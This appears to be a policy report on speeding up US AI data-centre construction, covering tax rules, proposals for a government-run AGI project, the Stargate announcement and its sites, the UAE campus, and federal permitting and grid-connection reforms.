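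The two camps disagree about one tax rule. A July 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. According to C3 News Magazine, the National Taxpayers Union opposes special tax breaks for data centres but wants states to copy this rule because it applies to businesses generally. AI Now Institute's *Repeal or Roll Back Federal Tax Incentives and Subsidies* calls for ending it for data centre equipment.

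Lincicome and Ramzanali agree that state and local subsidies should end, and Lincicome and AI Now want data centres to pay for their own power. But Lincicome's other proposals and AI Now's would have very different effects on how fast companies build. Lincicome wants quicker permits and grid connections, lower tariffs on transformers, and private power networks that developers could build without waiting for a utility. AI Now would prohibit federal approvals that bypass state and local authorities. It would also bar any data centre with federal support from using oil, gas or nuclear power, so the developer would have to find enough renewable electricity for every hour of the day.

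## The case for the state building and running it directly

Some people think advanced AI matters too much for the government to stop at loans and faster permits. With that kind of help, a company still decides what to train on its new chips, whom to sell to and how carefully to guard the resulting models. In a state-run programme, officials would make those decisions and could move chips, money and researchers to the work they thought most urgent. Some supporters want this in order to beat China, and others want to take power away from the companies' owners.

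### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his online essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work as well as people. He expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human, by 2030. He argued that a lead of a few months could decide a war, and that no government that understood this would leave the work to a start-up.

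He calls this a prediction rather than a recommendation, though he also thinks it is the only sane option. He expects it to happen much as the Covid response did in spring 2020, when Congress went within weeks from ignoring the virus to spending more than a tenth of national income on it. For AI, he expects Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. The leading labs would merge, at least nominally by choice, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

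Aschenbrenner suggests a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government, or a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing. The state would fund and direct the work, but companies would do much of it, and he doesn't expect the army to employ those researchers. He admits that this would give private companies an unusually large role in something he compares to nuclear weapons. Companies make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one.

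By November 2026, Congress had not provided the trillions and the labs had not merged, though his forecast still has up to two years to run. The four largest spenders had planned more than $700 billion of capital spending for 2026 alone. There were some signs of the pressure he expected. Early in the year, the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Fortune's AI editor, quoted on the discussion site SoylentNews, thought that using it would have been a kind of soft nationalisation. Altman said around the same time that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but he didn't think it was very likely.

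### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made the idea respectable in Washington. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, published that November, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI and listed this first among its ten most important recommendations. All 12 members approved the report.

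The measures it listed were more modest than the name suggests. Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that decides which orders a supplier must fill first. Neither measure would have the government own a data centre or run a lab. This is closer to facilitation than to the original Manhattan Project, in which the government owned the factories.

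A DX rating also would not put one AI project ahead of another if every AI server and transformer had one. The government would still have to choose which project mattered most.

The Commission seems to have turned to other priorities since then. Its first recommendation in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* was a single agency for export controls and sanctions. The 2025 priorities also included a national goal for quantum computing by 2030, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Another priority, on the race with China in AI and other technologies, was in a classified annex, which could still include some form of the AGI programme.

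In November 2026 the Commission made 30 more recommendations. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), those on AI include security reviews of Chinese models in sensitive uses and a requirement that chip exporters certify that sales to China don't use up manufacturing capacity America needs. The summary mentions no AGI programme.

New leadership probably doesn't explain the change. Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, the two commissioners who discussed the AGI proposal in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), were chair and vice chair by the time of the *2026 Annual Report to Congress*.

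But the Commission has since broadened its view of the competition. Its March 2026 paper *Two Loops* argues that China's freely available models need less compute to deploy, so Chinese factories can use AI and collect valuable data without the best chips. If China gains its advantage this way, being first to train an AGI would matter less than the Commission suggested in 2024.

### What one programme could do

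A single programme's most distinctive advantage is that it could pool chips. If four companies of equal size were each training their own model, a programme that used all their chips to train one model would have four times as much compute as any of them, or two doublings. At the seven-month doubling time of the largest sites, the programme would gain 14 months of growth at once. Aschenbrenner wants to use every available chip and to bring in allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. Facilitation may instead spread chips across more companies, because each new builder that gets help competes for the same supply.

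In practice the gain from pooling chips would be smaller. They sit on campuses far apart, which makes it harder to train one model on all of them. Many are busy serving customers, whose payments help fund the next data centre. Four separate companies also try different ideas, and a merged lab might drop the one that would have worked. Pooling would happen only once and wouldn't add any chips.

A state-run programme could also avoid some local obstacles. A county can refuse to rezone land for a private data centre, but it generally can't apply its zoning rules to a federal facility on federal land. The government would still have to connect the site to the grid, and Congress requires federal facilities to follow many of the same environmental laws as private ones. The government would need exemptions to build much faster, and it could give some of the same exemptions to companies instead.

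A government can also fund a data centre without forecasting revenue, as it does a warship. This would matter most after a crash, when private builders might stop building. But the funding would depend on Congress, which usually decides spending a year at a time. That is presumably why the Commission asked for multiyear contracts.

Aschenbrenner's own history of the atomic bomb shows how slowly a government can start. The physicist Enrico Fermi had to wait months for an early grant of $6,000, or about $135,000 in today's money. British officials concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee in charge ignored their report for months, and the full effort didn't begin until December. Leo Szilard, who had warned of the bomb early on, thought official short-sightedness had delayed the work by at least a year.

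Aschenbrenner's main argument is about security. He thinks no private company could keep its models from determined Chinese spies. A government project could vet researchers strictly, monitor them constantly, make them work in rooms built for classified material and guard the data centres. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which makes a similar case, Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab. If so, government help that speeds up American AI also speeds up China's, unless security improves first.

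None of this security would speed up the work. Some researchers would reject the rules, and many foreign researchers would struggle to get clearance.

### Safer or fairer, but not necessarily faster

Aschenbrenner thinks a government project would be both faster and safer. He expects it to build a trillion-dollar cluster in record time, but he thinks it would be safer partly because it could slow down. He imagines officials who see worrying signs in a new model and have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. A private lab that waited would risk losing its lead to a competitor, while a merged project would have no American competitor, though it would still face competition from China. He isn't confident that the government would handle such decisions well, but he is confident that start-ups would do worse.

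Aschenbrenner also argues that nobody should hold this much power without democratic control. He points out that Americans don't let chief executives command nuclear weapons, and that courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the government for centuries. But AI could weaken those restraints. Aschenbrenner says a chief executive could stage a coup without the lab's employees, because AI would by then be doing most of their work. Likewise, if AI had largely replaced a president's officials and soldiers, fewer people would be left to refuse an order.

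The Commission's proposal is almost entirely about speed. Its text on the AGI programme says nothing about testing models or keeping them under control.

Other supporters of public control care mainly about who owns AI. The journalist Spencer Ackerman also compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), but he objects that it belongs to "oligarchs" while other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at risk. Someone who shares that view could support nationalisation even if it slowed AI down, and might prefer it for that reason.

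Senator Bernie Sanders proposed something close to this in June 2026. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI* described his plan to transfer half the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other leading AI companies to a public fund. The government would get voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners. It could press for safer products or wider access, but investors who had lost half their holdings might be reluctant to pay for the next data centre.

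Ramzanali's public cloud is a more direct form of publicly owned compute. It could give universities and small companies access to chips they can't afford now, which would be a good answer to the complaint about concentrated ownership. But chips bought from failed data centres would already exist, so buying them wouldn't add to total compute.

Adam Thierer rejects all such plans in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He observes that every major technological revolution brings demands for political control or public ownership, always for much the same reasons. This is a fair warning against treating AI as unique, but it doesn't show that such demands are always wrong. Few people think governments should have left nuclear weapons to private companies.

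### Help with conditions attached

Governments can get some of these benefits without taking over if they help only companies that accept conditions, such as the security requirements in the Institute for Progress's plan. They could also require tests before a company releases a model, or reserve part of a site's computing time for public research. Governments can't easily use conditions to pool rival companies' chips or put them under one command, so this approach addresses the arguments about security and fairness better than the argument about speed.

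In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) proposes that the public get a share of the gains. AI companies that benefit from public compute, government contracts, energy support or access to chips would give the government small non-voting stakes, or warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. The returns could fund public compute, retraining or a dividend for citizens. Kalash thinks the companies would benefit too, because voters distrust them. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. By August, Congress's research service had published a briefing on the idea, *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

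An equity stake is easy to enforce, since the government holds shares that rise in value if the company does well. But non-voting shares give officials no say over security or testing, and a government that profits from a company has one more reason not to restrict it.

Rules about security or testing work only if someone will punish a company that breaks them. Suppose a developer leases federal land, promises to protect its site against spies, and opens a gigawatt of capacity. A year later, an inspector finds that the site's security falls short of what the developer promised. A fine of a few million dollars would mean little to the owner of a site that, on Huang's estimate, brings in $40 billion a year. The agency could close the site, but it would lose the gigawatt it had leased the land to get. If officials had justified the lease as a way to beat China, closing the site would be even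 harder, and the company would know that.

The government has more leverage over a company before its data centre opens. It could withhold the last part of a loan, or the electricity connection, until inspectors approved the site's security. Companies would probably accept a lot to avoid a delay. But loans are a poor way to impose security rules on the largest companies, because companies like Microsoft can borrow elsewhere. Conditions on electricity or permits would reach more of the companies that matter.

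Officials also have to want to impose the conditions. President Biden attached some to the use of federal land in Executive Order 14141, but President Trump revoked the order six months later. The threat against Anthropic shows that the government is willing to pressure an AI company, though the law it threatened to use is for making companies accept government contracts. The companies expect to keep control of their models. When a member of the public asked whether OpenAI's contracts would oblige it to give the military access to an AGI, its head of national security partnerships, Katherine Mulligan, said no: "We control which models we deploy."

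A state-run programme of the kind Aschenbrenner expects would still depend on the same engineers, chips and cloud companies. Once the labs had merged, officials unhappy with the work would have no rival lab to hire. Full public ownership would give officials more control, but the government would then be inspecting its own data centres while trying to finish them as fast as it could.

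## Did the Stargate announcement cause any building?

President Trump announced Stargate on 21 January 2025, his second day back in office, with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle beside him. The companies planned to spend $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI by 2029. At the launch, the government acted only as host and put in no money, so Stargate is a good test of what a presidential announcement can do by itself.

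The Stargate announcement probably caused very little building. The only American Stargate campus known to be running, in Abilene, Texas, was already under construction nearly eight months before the announcement. Work on the other sites began afterwards, but OpenAI's contracts explain that work better than the president's support does.

### Work that had already started

The name Stargate dates from 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI used it for a planned $100 billion supercomputer. *OpenAI and partners are building a massive AI data center in Texas* describes the five-phase plan that included it. Oracle and SoftBank became the main partners later. Three days after the White House event, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI and other companies had been working on the new deal months before Trump won the election.

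Developers at Abilene first planned to mine cryptocurrency, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). They changed their designs after ChatGPT set off the AI boom. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first land clearing to 31 May 2024. The site already had a 200 MW substation, built in 2022, which could power the first two buildings once the developers expanded it. Oracle leased the campus from the developer Crusoe. Data Center Dynamics reported at the launch that work was under way, and Ellison told the White House audience that ten data centres were already under construction.

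The first building took 16 months from land clearing to full operation. Epoch AI thinks Buildings 3 and 4 took about as long and began operating in late May 2026. If so, crews began clearing land for them in about January 2025, and somebody must have ordered them earlier. At most, the announcement could account for Buildings 5 to 8, which together have 412 MW of server power. Ellison's count of ten suggests that the partners had already planned those too.

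### Who promised what

OpenAI said in *Announcing The Stargate Project* that the venture would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". Son was a little more cautious at the White House, calling $500 billion a goal, according to Fortune (2025). The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations.

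The Information, a technology news site, reported that SoftBank and OpenAI would each put in $19 billion and Oracle and MGX $7 billion each. That adds up to $52 billion, so almost half of the first $100 billion had to come from other investors and loans. SoftBank was responsible for raising the debt, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025). Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, said the partners didn't have the money, which Altman denied.

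Trump himself promised to use executive orders and emergency declarations to help the venture build, especially its power supply. S&P analysts thought OpenAI had picked the date for publicity (S&P Global, *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure*, 2025). OpenAI could have announced the same plan from its own offices, so Trump's effect is only the difference his presence made, which is harder to identify than the effect of the plan itself.

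### The lease mattered more than the launch

In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that the project had not started and had raised none of the $500 billion. It blamed uncertain markets, doubts about the value of AI hardware, and American trade policy, which was controlled by the president who had announced the project.

Yet Oracle had been delivering racks of chips to Abilene since June. The two accounts are consistent because "Stargate" meant both a joint venture and a label that OpenAI put on data centres other companies were financing. In May, JPMorgan had agreed to lend $2.3 billion for Abilene, where the developers had Oracle as their tenant. Banks ordinarily finance data centres this way, and they don't need a president's involvement to do it.

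The largest commitment came in July 2025, when Oracle and OpenAI agreed to develop 4.5 GW of new capacity at a cost of more than $300 billion, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*. In September, OpenAI named five more sites, which brought its planned capacity to nearly 7 GW, according to Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate*. OpenAI said this put Stargate ahead of schedule, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US* reported, but it was ahead only in finding sites, as none of the five had opened.

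Crews were already clearing the land for one of them, in Shackelford County near Abilene, when the developer Vantage announced it in August as a $25 billion campus called Frontier. OpenAI included it in Stargate a month later. Vantage may well have expected Oracle's business from the start, since Bloomberg reported in August that Oracle was likely to lease part of the campus. If so, the July agreement is a much more likely cause of the project than the January launch.

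OpenAI wanted far more compute and had just become free to buy it from Oracle, which is enough to explain the July agreement without the launch. Microsoft, once OpenAI's only cloud provider, had changed their contract on the day of the launch to let OpenAI buy computing elsewhere whenever Microsoft declined to supply it.

### The expansion that OpenAI dropped

Starting in mid-2025, the partners discussed expanding Abilene's facility power from about 1.2 GW to 2 GW. Bloomberg reported on 6 March 2026 that the talks had failed over financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its needs. Some coverage exaggerated this report. Tom's Hardware's headline *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled* could have led a hurried reader to think the whole campus was cancelled, although the article made clear that work there continued. LeMagIT's *IA américaine* reported that OpenAI and Oracle were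 giving up the site, including six buildings then under construction.

Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect". It said two buildings were fully operational and that it had finished leasing sites for the 4.5 GW agreement. Neither statement addressed the expansion, as Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. A Bloomberg journalist then clarified that the companies had dropped only the expansion lease and that the larger agreement was on track. OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, Sachin Katti, confirmed that the company had considered expanding Abilene but decided to put the capacity elsewhere.

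Bloomberg was therefore right about the expansion, and LeMagIT was wrong about the campus. Oracle was right that the original eight buildings were going ahead, but it overstated their progress by saying they were on schedule. Tom's Hardware had reported that the last six would be finished in mid-2026, but in April Oracle posted that only 200 MW was operational. Epoch AI then moved its estimate for the last two buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*.

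The Information instead attributed the decision to a delay in power for the expansion, which would not be ready for about a year. By then OpenAI could have bought Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, so it had little reason to commit to a building full of older ones. If this is right, the president's support had not solved OpenAI's main problem, which was the wait for power.

Microsoft took over the expansion before the end of March. Crusoe will build Microsoft two data centres and a 900 MW power plant next to OpenAI's campus. The site was prepared, had a power plant on the way, and had another rich tenant within weeks, so even if the launch had persuaded OpenAI to take it, much of the effect would have been to keep Microsoft out.

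### What is running now

Oracle told investors on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings to OpenAI, with 618 MW of server power. Epoch AI estimates that the last two began operating around 1 November, bringing the total to 824 MW, but Oracle hasn't given a date for them. The complete campus would have the equivalent of about a million H100 chips and a total cost of $31.2 billion.

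Epoch AI's pages on the other main Stargate sites record no computing power at any of them. The pages, last updated between May and July, are *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* and *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*.

| Site | Land clearing began | Server power running | Server power planned | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
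| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | 618 MW delivered, 824 MW estimated | 824 MW | November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | August 2025 | 0 | 1,400 MW | November 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | September 2025 | 0 | 857 MW | End of 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | October 2025 | 0 | 1,750 MW | End of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | December 2025 | 0 | 988 MW | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | January 2026 | 0 | 902 MW | End of 2028 |

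The six sites add up to 6.7 GW of planned server power, of which 9% to 12% is running. The table leaves out a seventh site, at Lordstown in Ohio, which is mainly a factory and will probably have less than 0.3 GW. It also leaves out a planned 10 GW campus in Ohio that OpenAI leased in August, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). The table's zeros may be slightly out of date, because Milam County's first building was due for handover by October, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). After handover, a tenant still has to install and test its chips.

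There is also little sign that the launch made construction faster. According to Epoch AI, large sites have typically taken two to two and a half years from land clearing to reach a gigawatt. Abilene will have taken about 29 months to reach its full size, which is an ordinary pace. Its first building took 16 months, half of them before the launch, while Epoch AI expects the first building in Shackelford County to take two years.

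The sites that broke ground after January 2025 could still open earlier than they would have without the announcement. But none of them is known to have added any compute by late 2026.

### How an announcement could still matter

A president can get companies to invest without spending government money, by convincing each of them that the others will invest. Suppose a transformer maker would gain $50 million from a bigger factory if a data centre goes ahead, but lose $100 million if it doesn't. It will expand only if it thinks the chance of the data centre going ahead is above two in three. The data centre's lender is also waiting, because it doesn't know whether the transformers will arrive. If a White House launch raises the transformer maker's estimate from 60% to 70%, the transformer maker will expand, and the lender will have one less reason to hold back.

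This works only if people believe the announcement, and Musk was casting doubt on Stargate's finances within a day or so. A signed lease is usually more convincing, because a tenant that backs out may still owe rent. It would be good evidence of coordination if a bank had lent before a tenant signed, or had charged Stargate less than a similar project without a famous launch. JPMorgan's loan doesn't count, because Oracle was already the site's tenant. A supplier's records could also help if they showed that it approved a new factory because of the launch, before it had any orders.

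Investors might also have taken the launch as a sign that officials would treat Stargate favourably. A lender worries less about a permit if it thinks the president wants the project to succeed. Faster approvals or grid connections for Stargate sites than for their neighbours would be evidence of such treatment. Microsoft's new buildings at Abilene will make a useful comparison, because they have the same developer and location but no Stargate label.

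So far there is little sign of special treatment. At least three of the seven American sites will use their own gas plants to avoid the long wait for a grid connection, according to Epoch AI. They wouldn't need these plants if officials had moved them to the front of the queue. The campus in Shackelford County also had to wait for state regulators. Its power supplier, VoltaGrid, had a permit for 709 MW of gas engines, less than half of what the site needs. VoltaGrid received a permit for 2,582 MW on 19 November 2026, just after Texas ended a two-month pause in approving such plants, according to Thomas's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (2026). The incoming governor had said during her campaign that she would pause all data centre permits again. Trump's support for Stargate gives him no authority over either decision.

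The third possibility is that rivals such as Google or Meta might have built more after January 2025 because they feared that OpenAI would get ahead. This could be the largest effect. If the launch raised the four biggest spenders' plans for 2026 by 1%, the extra $7 billion would pay for about 140 MW. That increase would be almost impossible to see in the companies' accounts, because their spending was already rising quickly and they had many other reasons to build. Board papers that gave Stargate as the reason for a bigger budget would be much better evidence than total spending. They would still need to show how much of the increase was due to the president's role rather than OpenAI's, because rivals would have heard about a $500 billion plan without him.

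### Stargate in other countries

OpenAI and its partners also planned to expand Stargate to other countries, including Britain, Norway, Argentina and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In Argentina, OpenAI and Sur Energy signed a letter of intent in October 2025 for a site of up to 500 MW, at a cost of up to $25 billion. By May 2026 nothing further had happened, and the economy ministry said it had not received an application under its incentive scheme for large investments.

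The UAE project has gone much further. In May 2025, the partners promised a 1 GW cluster near Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned 5 GW campus. The Emirati company G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, according to Converge Digest, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. Khazna, G42's data centre company, said in August 2026 that it was on track to hand over capacity that year. A Khazna executive said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that two 100 MW buildings had been enclosed within about a year of the announcement.

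There is less independent evidence. The latest satellite image in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* is from November 2025. As of 18 November 2026, it still listed no capacity as running, but projected the first 200 MW for December and the full gigawatt for January 2028.

The Emirati government does far more than announce projects. Its national security adviser controls G42, and state-backed companies plan power plants, transmission lines and much of the electricity demand together, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Two of them are building a 1 GW gas plant for data centres. This is closer to a state-run programme than anything the United States has done for Stargate, so the speed of the work in Abu Dhabi is weak evidence about the value of a presidential launch.

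War has since made the later phases less certain. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and a military video named Stargate as a target in April. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report that the government is now replacing the single 5 GW campus with smaller sites around the country, some of them possibly underground. Reuters couldn't establish the effect on cost or timing. The first phase is going ahead, but the later phases are still only planned.

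The UAE also needed the American government to allow exports of advanced AI chips. Exporters had to get a licence from the Commerce Department, because officials feared that the technology could leak to China. Approval could take months, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Press reports of the export agreements suggested that the project could get about 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

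That allowance would have been enough for the first phase but not for the rest. One building at Abilene uses 103 MW to run about 50,000 chips, so 100,000 chips would use roughly 200 MW. At 200 MW a year, a full gigawatt would take about five years, or somewhat less with newer chips, which each use more power. Epoch AI expects the buildings and electricity to be ready much sooner, so from 2027 the export limit could have become the main cause of delay.

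The Commerce Department removed the licence requirement for G42 and for American companies in the UAE on 10 July 2026, as The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items* reported. Officials gave the UAE's support in the war with Iran as a reason. The change lets G42 buy chips without a licence for at least nine months. Critics pointed out that G42's controller had become a major business partner of the Trump family, though the White House denied any conflict of interest.

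If the UAE finishes the gigawatt by 2028, the export decision will probably have contributed more than any announcement. But that decision only removed an obstacle that Washington had created, and as long as chips are scarce, most of the chips that Abu Dhabi gets sooner would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

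## Do faster federal permits shorten construction?

Two presidents have ordered federal agencies to issue permits faster, but their orders have probably saved little time so far, because states, towns and utilities make most of the decisions that delay data centres. Stargate's campus in Shackelford County, for example, had President Trump's support but still waited until November 2026 for a state permit for its gas engines. Faster federal permits cost taxpayers little, and even free-market critics of subsidies want them.

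### Who approves a data centre

A developer that builds on private land with private money may never need a federal permit.

| Approval | Who decides | When a developer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building permits | County or city | Nearly always |
| Air permit | Usually a state agency, under federal law | For gas turbines and backup generators |
| Interconnection | Utility and grid operator | Unless the site makes all its own power |
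| Wetlands permit | Army Corps of Engineers | If the work would fill protected waters |
| Federal environmental review | The federal agency involved | Only with federal land, money or a federal permit |

Reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) cover only the decisions of federal agencies. A data centre built on dry private farmland with a bank loan involves no such decision, so even repealing the law would not make it open sooner.

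The federal government has more influence over air permits. State agencies issue most of these permits under the federal Clean Air Act, so the Environmental Protection Agency can make them easier to get by changing its rules. Federal and state regulators share authority over grid connections. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the high-voltage network between states, and state commissions regulate the utilities that sell power to customers.

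### Biden's order and its conditions

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), six days before he left office. Its permit deadlines applied only to data centres on federal land. The order required the defence and energy departments each to look for at least three sites where a company could train models as good as the best of the day. They were to choose developers by the end of June 2025 and aim to issue every construction permit by the end of that year. Developers would try to start building by 1 January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

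To make those dates possible, the Defense Department would study the usual environmental effects of AI data centres once, and each site's review would build on that study. Officials would try to finish wildlife consultations within 90 days.

In return, the developer would have to accept conditions that few private landlords would impose:

- buy enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour;
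- pay for the environmental reviews, any new power lines and the market value of the land;
- meet federal standards for protecting the buildings, the computers and the trained models;
- work with the government's AI Safety Institute on testing models developed or run at the site;
- give the government access to models for national-security work on terms no worse than the market's;
- make plans to offer spare computing to start-ups and small firms;
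- buy some advanced chips made in the United States, or plan to.

The clean-power rule was probably the most likely to cause delay. A solar farm produces no power at night, so the developer would also need many batteries, or else geothermal wells or a reactor, either of which could take longer to build than the data centre. The permit deadlines mainly sped up reviews that developers needed only because they had chosen federal land, so a company that already had a good private site had little reason to apply.

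Trump revoked the order in July 2025, more than five months before the target date for starting construction, so the timetable was never tested.

### Trump's replacement

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which proposed more than 90 federal actions, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). One of its three main aims was to build AI infrastructure in the United States. The plan was a policy document and did not itself change any permits. Trump addressed permits in Executive Order 14318, signed the same day.

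*Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) defines a data centre project as one that needs more than 100 MW of new power for AI work. A project qualifies for help if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 MW of demand, it protects national security, or any of four cabinet secretaries selects it.

These tests exclude almost no data centre projects, because the order only counts a site as one if it needs more than 100 MW, which is enough to pass the power test. At $50 billion per gigawatt, a 100 MW site would also cost about $5 billion, ten times the spending threshold. The average large American project in the pipeline, at 62 MW, is too small to count, and a cabinet secretary can't add it. The $500 million test matters more for the suppliers that the order also covers, such as power plants, transmission lines and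 factories that make transformers or chips.

Trump gave agencies ten days to list their existing categorical exclusions that might help these projects. He told the White House's environmental council to work with agencies on new ones. The federal Permitting Council could also publish a project's review timetable online, which might embarrass a slow agency into moving faster but wouldn't reduce delays in county permitting.

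The order also covers projects that take public money. Federal aid can trigger a NEPA review if the agency has substantial control over how a developer uses it. Under the order, officials presume that an agency lacks such control when its aid covers less than half of a project's cost. A developer could therefore borrow $20 billion from the government towards a $50 billion site, and officials would presume that the loan needs no review. A court might still disagree, since a president can't change the statute. Even if the presumption holds, it only removes a delay that the loan would have caused, so it can't get the site built sooner than bank financing would.

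For wildlife, agencies would hold one consultation covering common construction work over the next ten years, instead of a new one for each site. They would do this only after the energy and interior departments had identified federal sites, so a developer on private land might gain nothing. For water, the Army had 180 days to review whether data centres needed their own nationwide permit.

Trump's order kept none of Biden's conditions on clean power, security or model testing. It also extends beyond federal land, because in it Trump told the Environmental Protection Agency to revise its air, water and waste rules to help qualifying projects everywhere. A looser air rule could save time at a site with its own gas plant if the state agency then issued the permit faster.

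Faster permits could have the largest effect on transmission lines, which often cross federal land or protected waters. But a line takes ten years on average. Even if officials cut that time in half, a line proposed on the day Trump signed the order would not open until mid-2030.

### A small change to the wetlands permit

The Army Corps of Engineers issues nationwide permits, which approve in advance common types of minor work in wetlands and streams. In January 2026 it finalised a new set and named data centres, including AI facilities, in the permit for commercial developments. According to Sidley's *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications* (2026), the Corps kept the main restrictions. A project can destroy no more than half an acre of protected waters, and its developer has to notify the Corps before starting work.

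The permit's list of commercial developments only gives examples, so a data centre could probably have used the permit before the change. NRDC's *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands* therefore seems to overstate the change by calling it "a new shortcut for data centers". The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *US Army Corps of Engineers announces publication of 2026 nationwide permits* described the whole set of permits, which took effect on 15 March, as having "no major changes from 2021".

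Naming data centres might save a developer an argument with the local Corps office. But a developer planning to fill two acres of wetland still has to redraw its plans or apply for a slower individual permit.

### Which delay matters

Suppose a site needs 6 months for permits, 18 for construction and 36 for interconnection, and all three start on the same day. The site opens after 36 months, when interconnection, the slowest of the three, is finished.

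| Case | Permits | Construction | Interconnection | Opening | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 months | 18 months | 36 months | Month 36 | None |
| No permits needed | 0 | 18 months | 36 months | Month 36 | None |
| Faster interconnection | 6 months | 18 months | 24 months | Month 24 | 12 months |
| Much faster interconnection | 6 months | 18 months | 12 months | Month 18 | 18 months |

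Abolishing permits would not make a data centre ready any sooner, but cutting the wait for a grid connection to 24 months would save a year. Cutting that wait by another year would save only six more months, because construction would then be the slowest step.

A developer usually has to get some of its permits before it can build. If construction has to wait for all of them, the building is finished in month 24 and waits a year for power. If the developer needed no permits, it would finish the building in month 18 and wait 18 months for power. The data centre would open in month 36 either way, but in the second case the developer would pay interest on an empty building for six months longer.

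Permits matter much more if the developer makes all its own electricity. If it can get gas turbines during the 18 months of construction, the data centre would open in month 24, after six months of permits and 18 months of building. Without the permits, it would open in month 18. But state agencies issue the air permits for those turbines.

The 36 months of interconnection include studies and building work. If the studies take 24 months and building the new lines and substations takes 12, halving the study time saves a year. If the studies take 12 months, halving them saves six months, and the time needed for the building work depends on how soon transformers and construction crews are available.

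### Faster connections to the grid

The federal government could therefore save much more time on grid connections than on its own permits. On 23 October 2025 the energy secretary told FERC to consider rules for connecting customers that use more than 20 MW, according to FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000*. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to defend their existing rules or propose better ones. It chose this instead of writing one national rule.

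FERC wanted the operators to address slow studies and costs that might fall on other customers. It also wanted rules for data centres next to power plants, services for customers willing to cut their electricity use, and joint studies of data centres and the plants that supply them. States would still control power-plant sites and retail electricity rates.

Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) notes that the orders changed no connection rules by themselves. They covered only the six regions, according to Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* (2026). Texas has its own grid operator and isn't one of the six, so the orders don't help Abilene or the two other large Stargate sites in the state.

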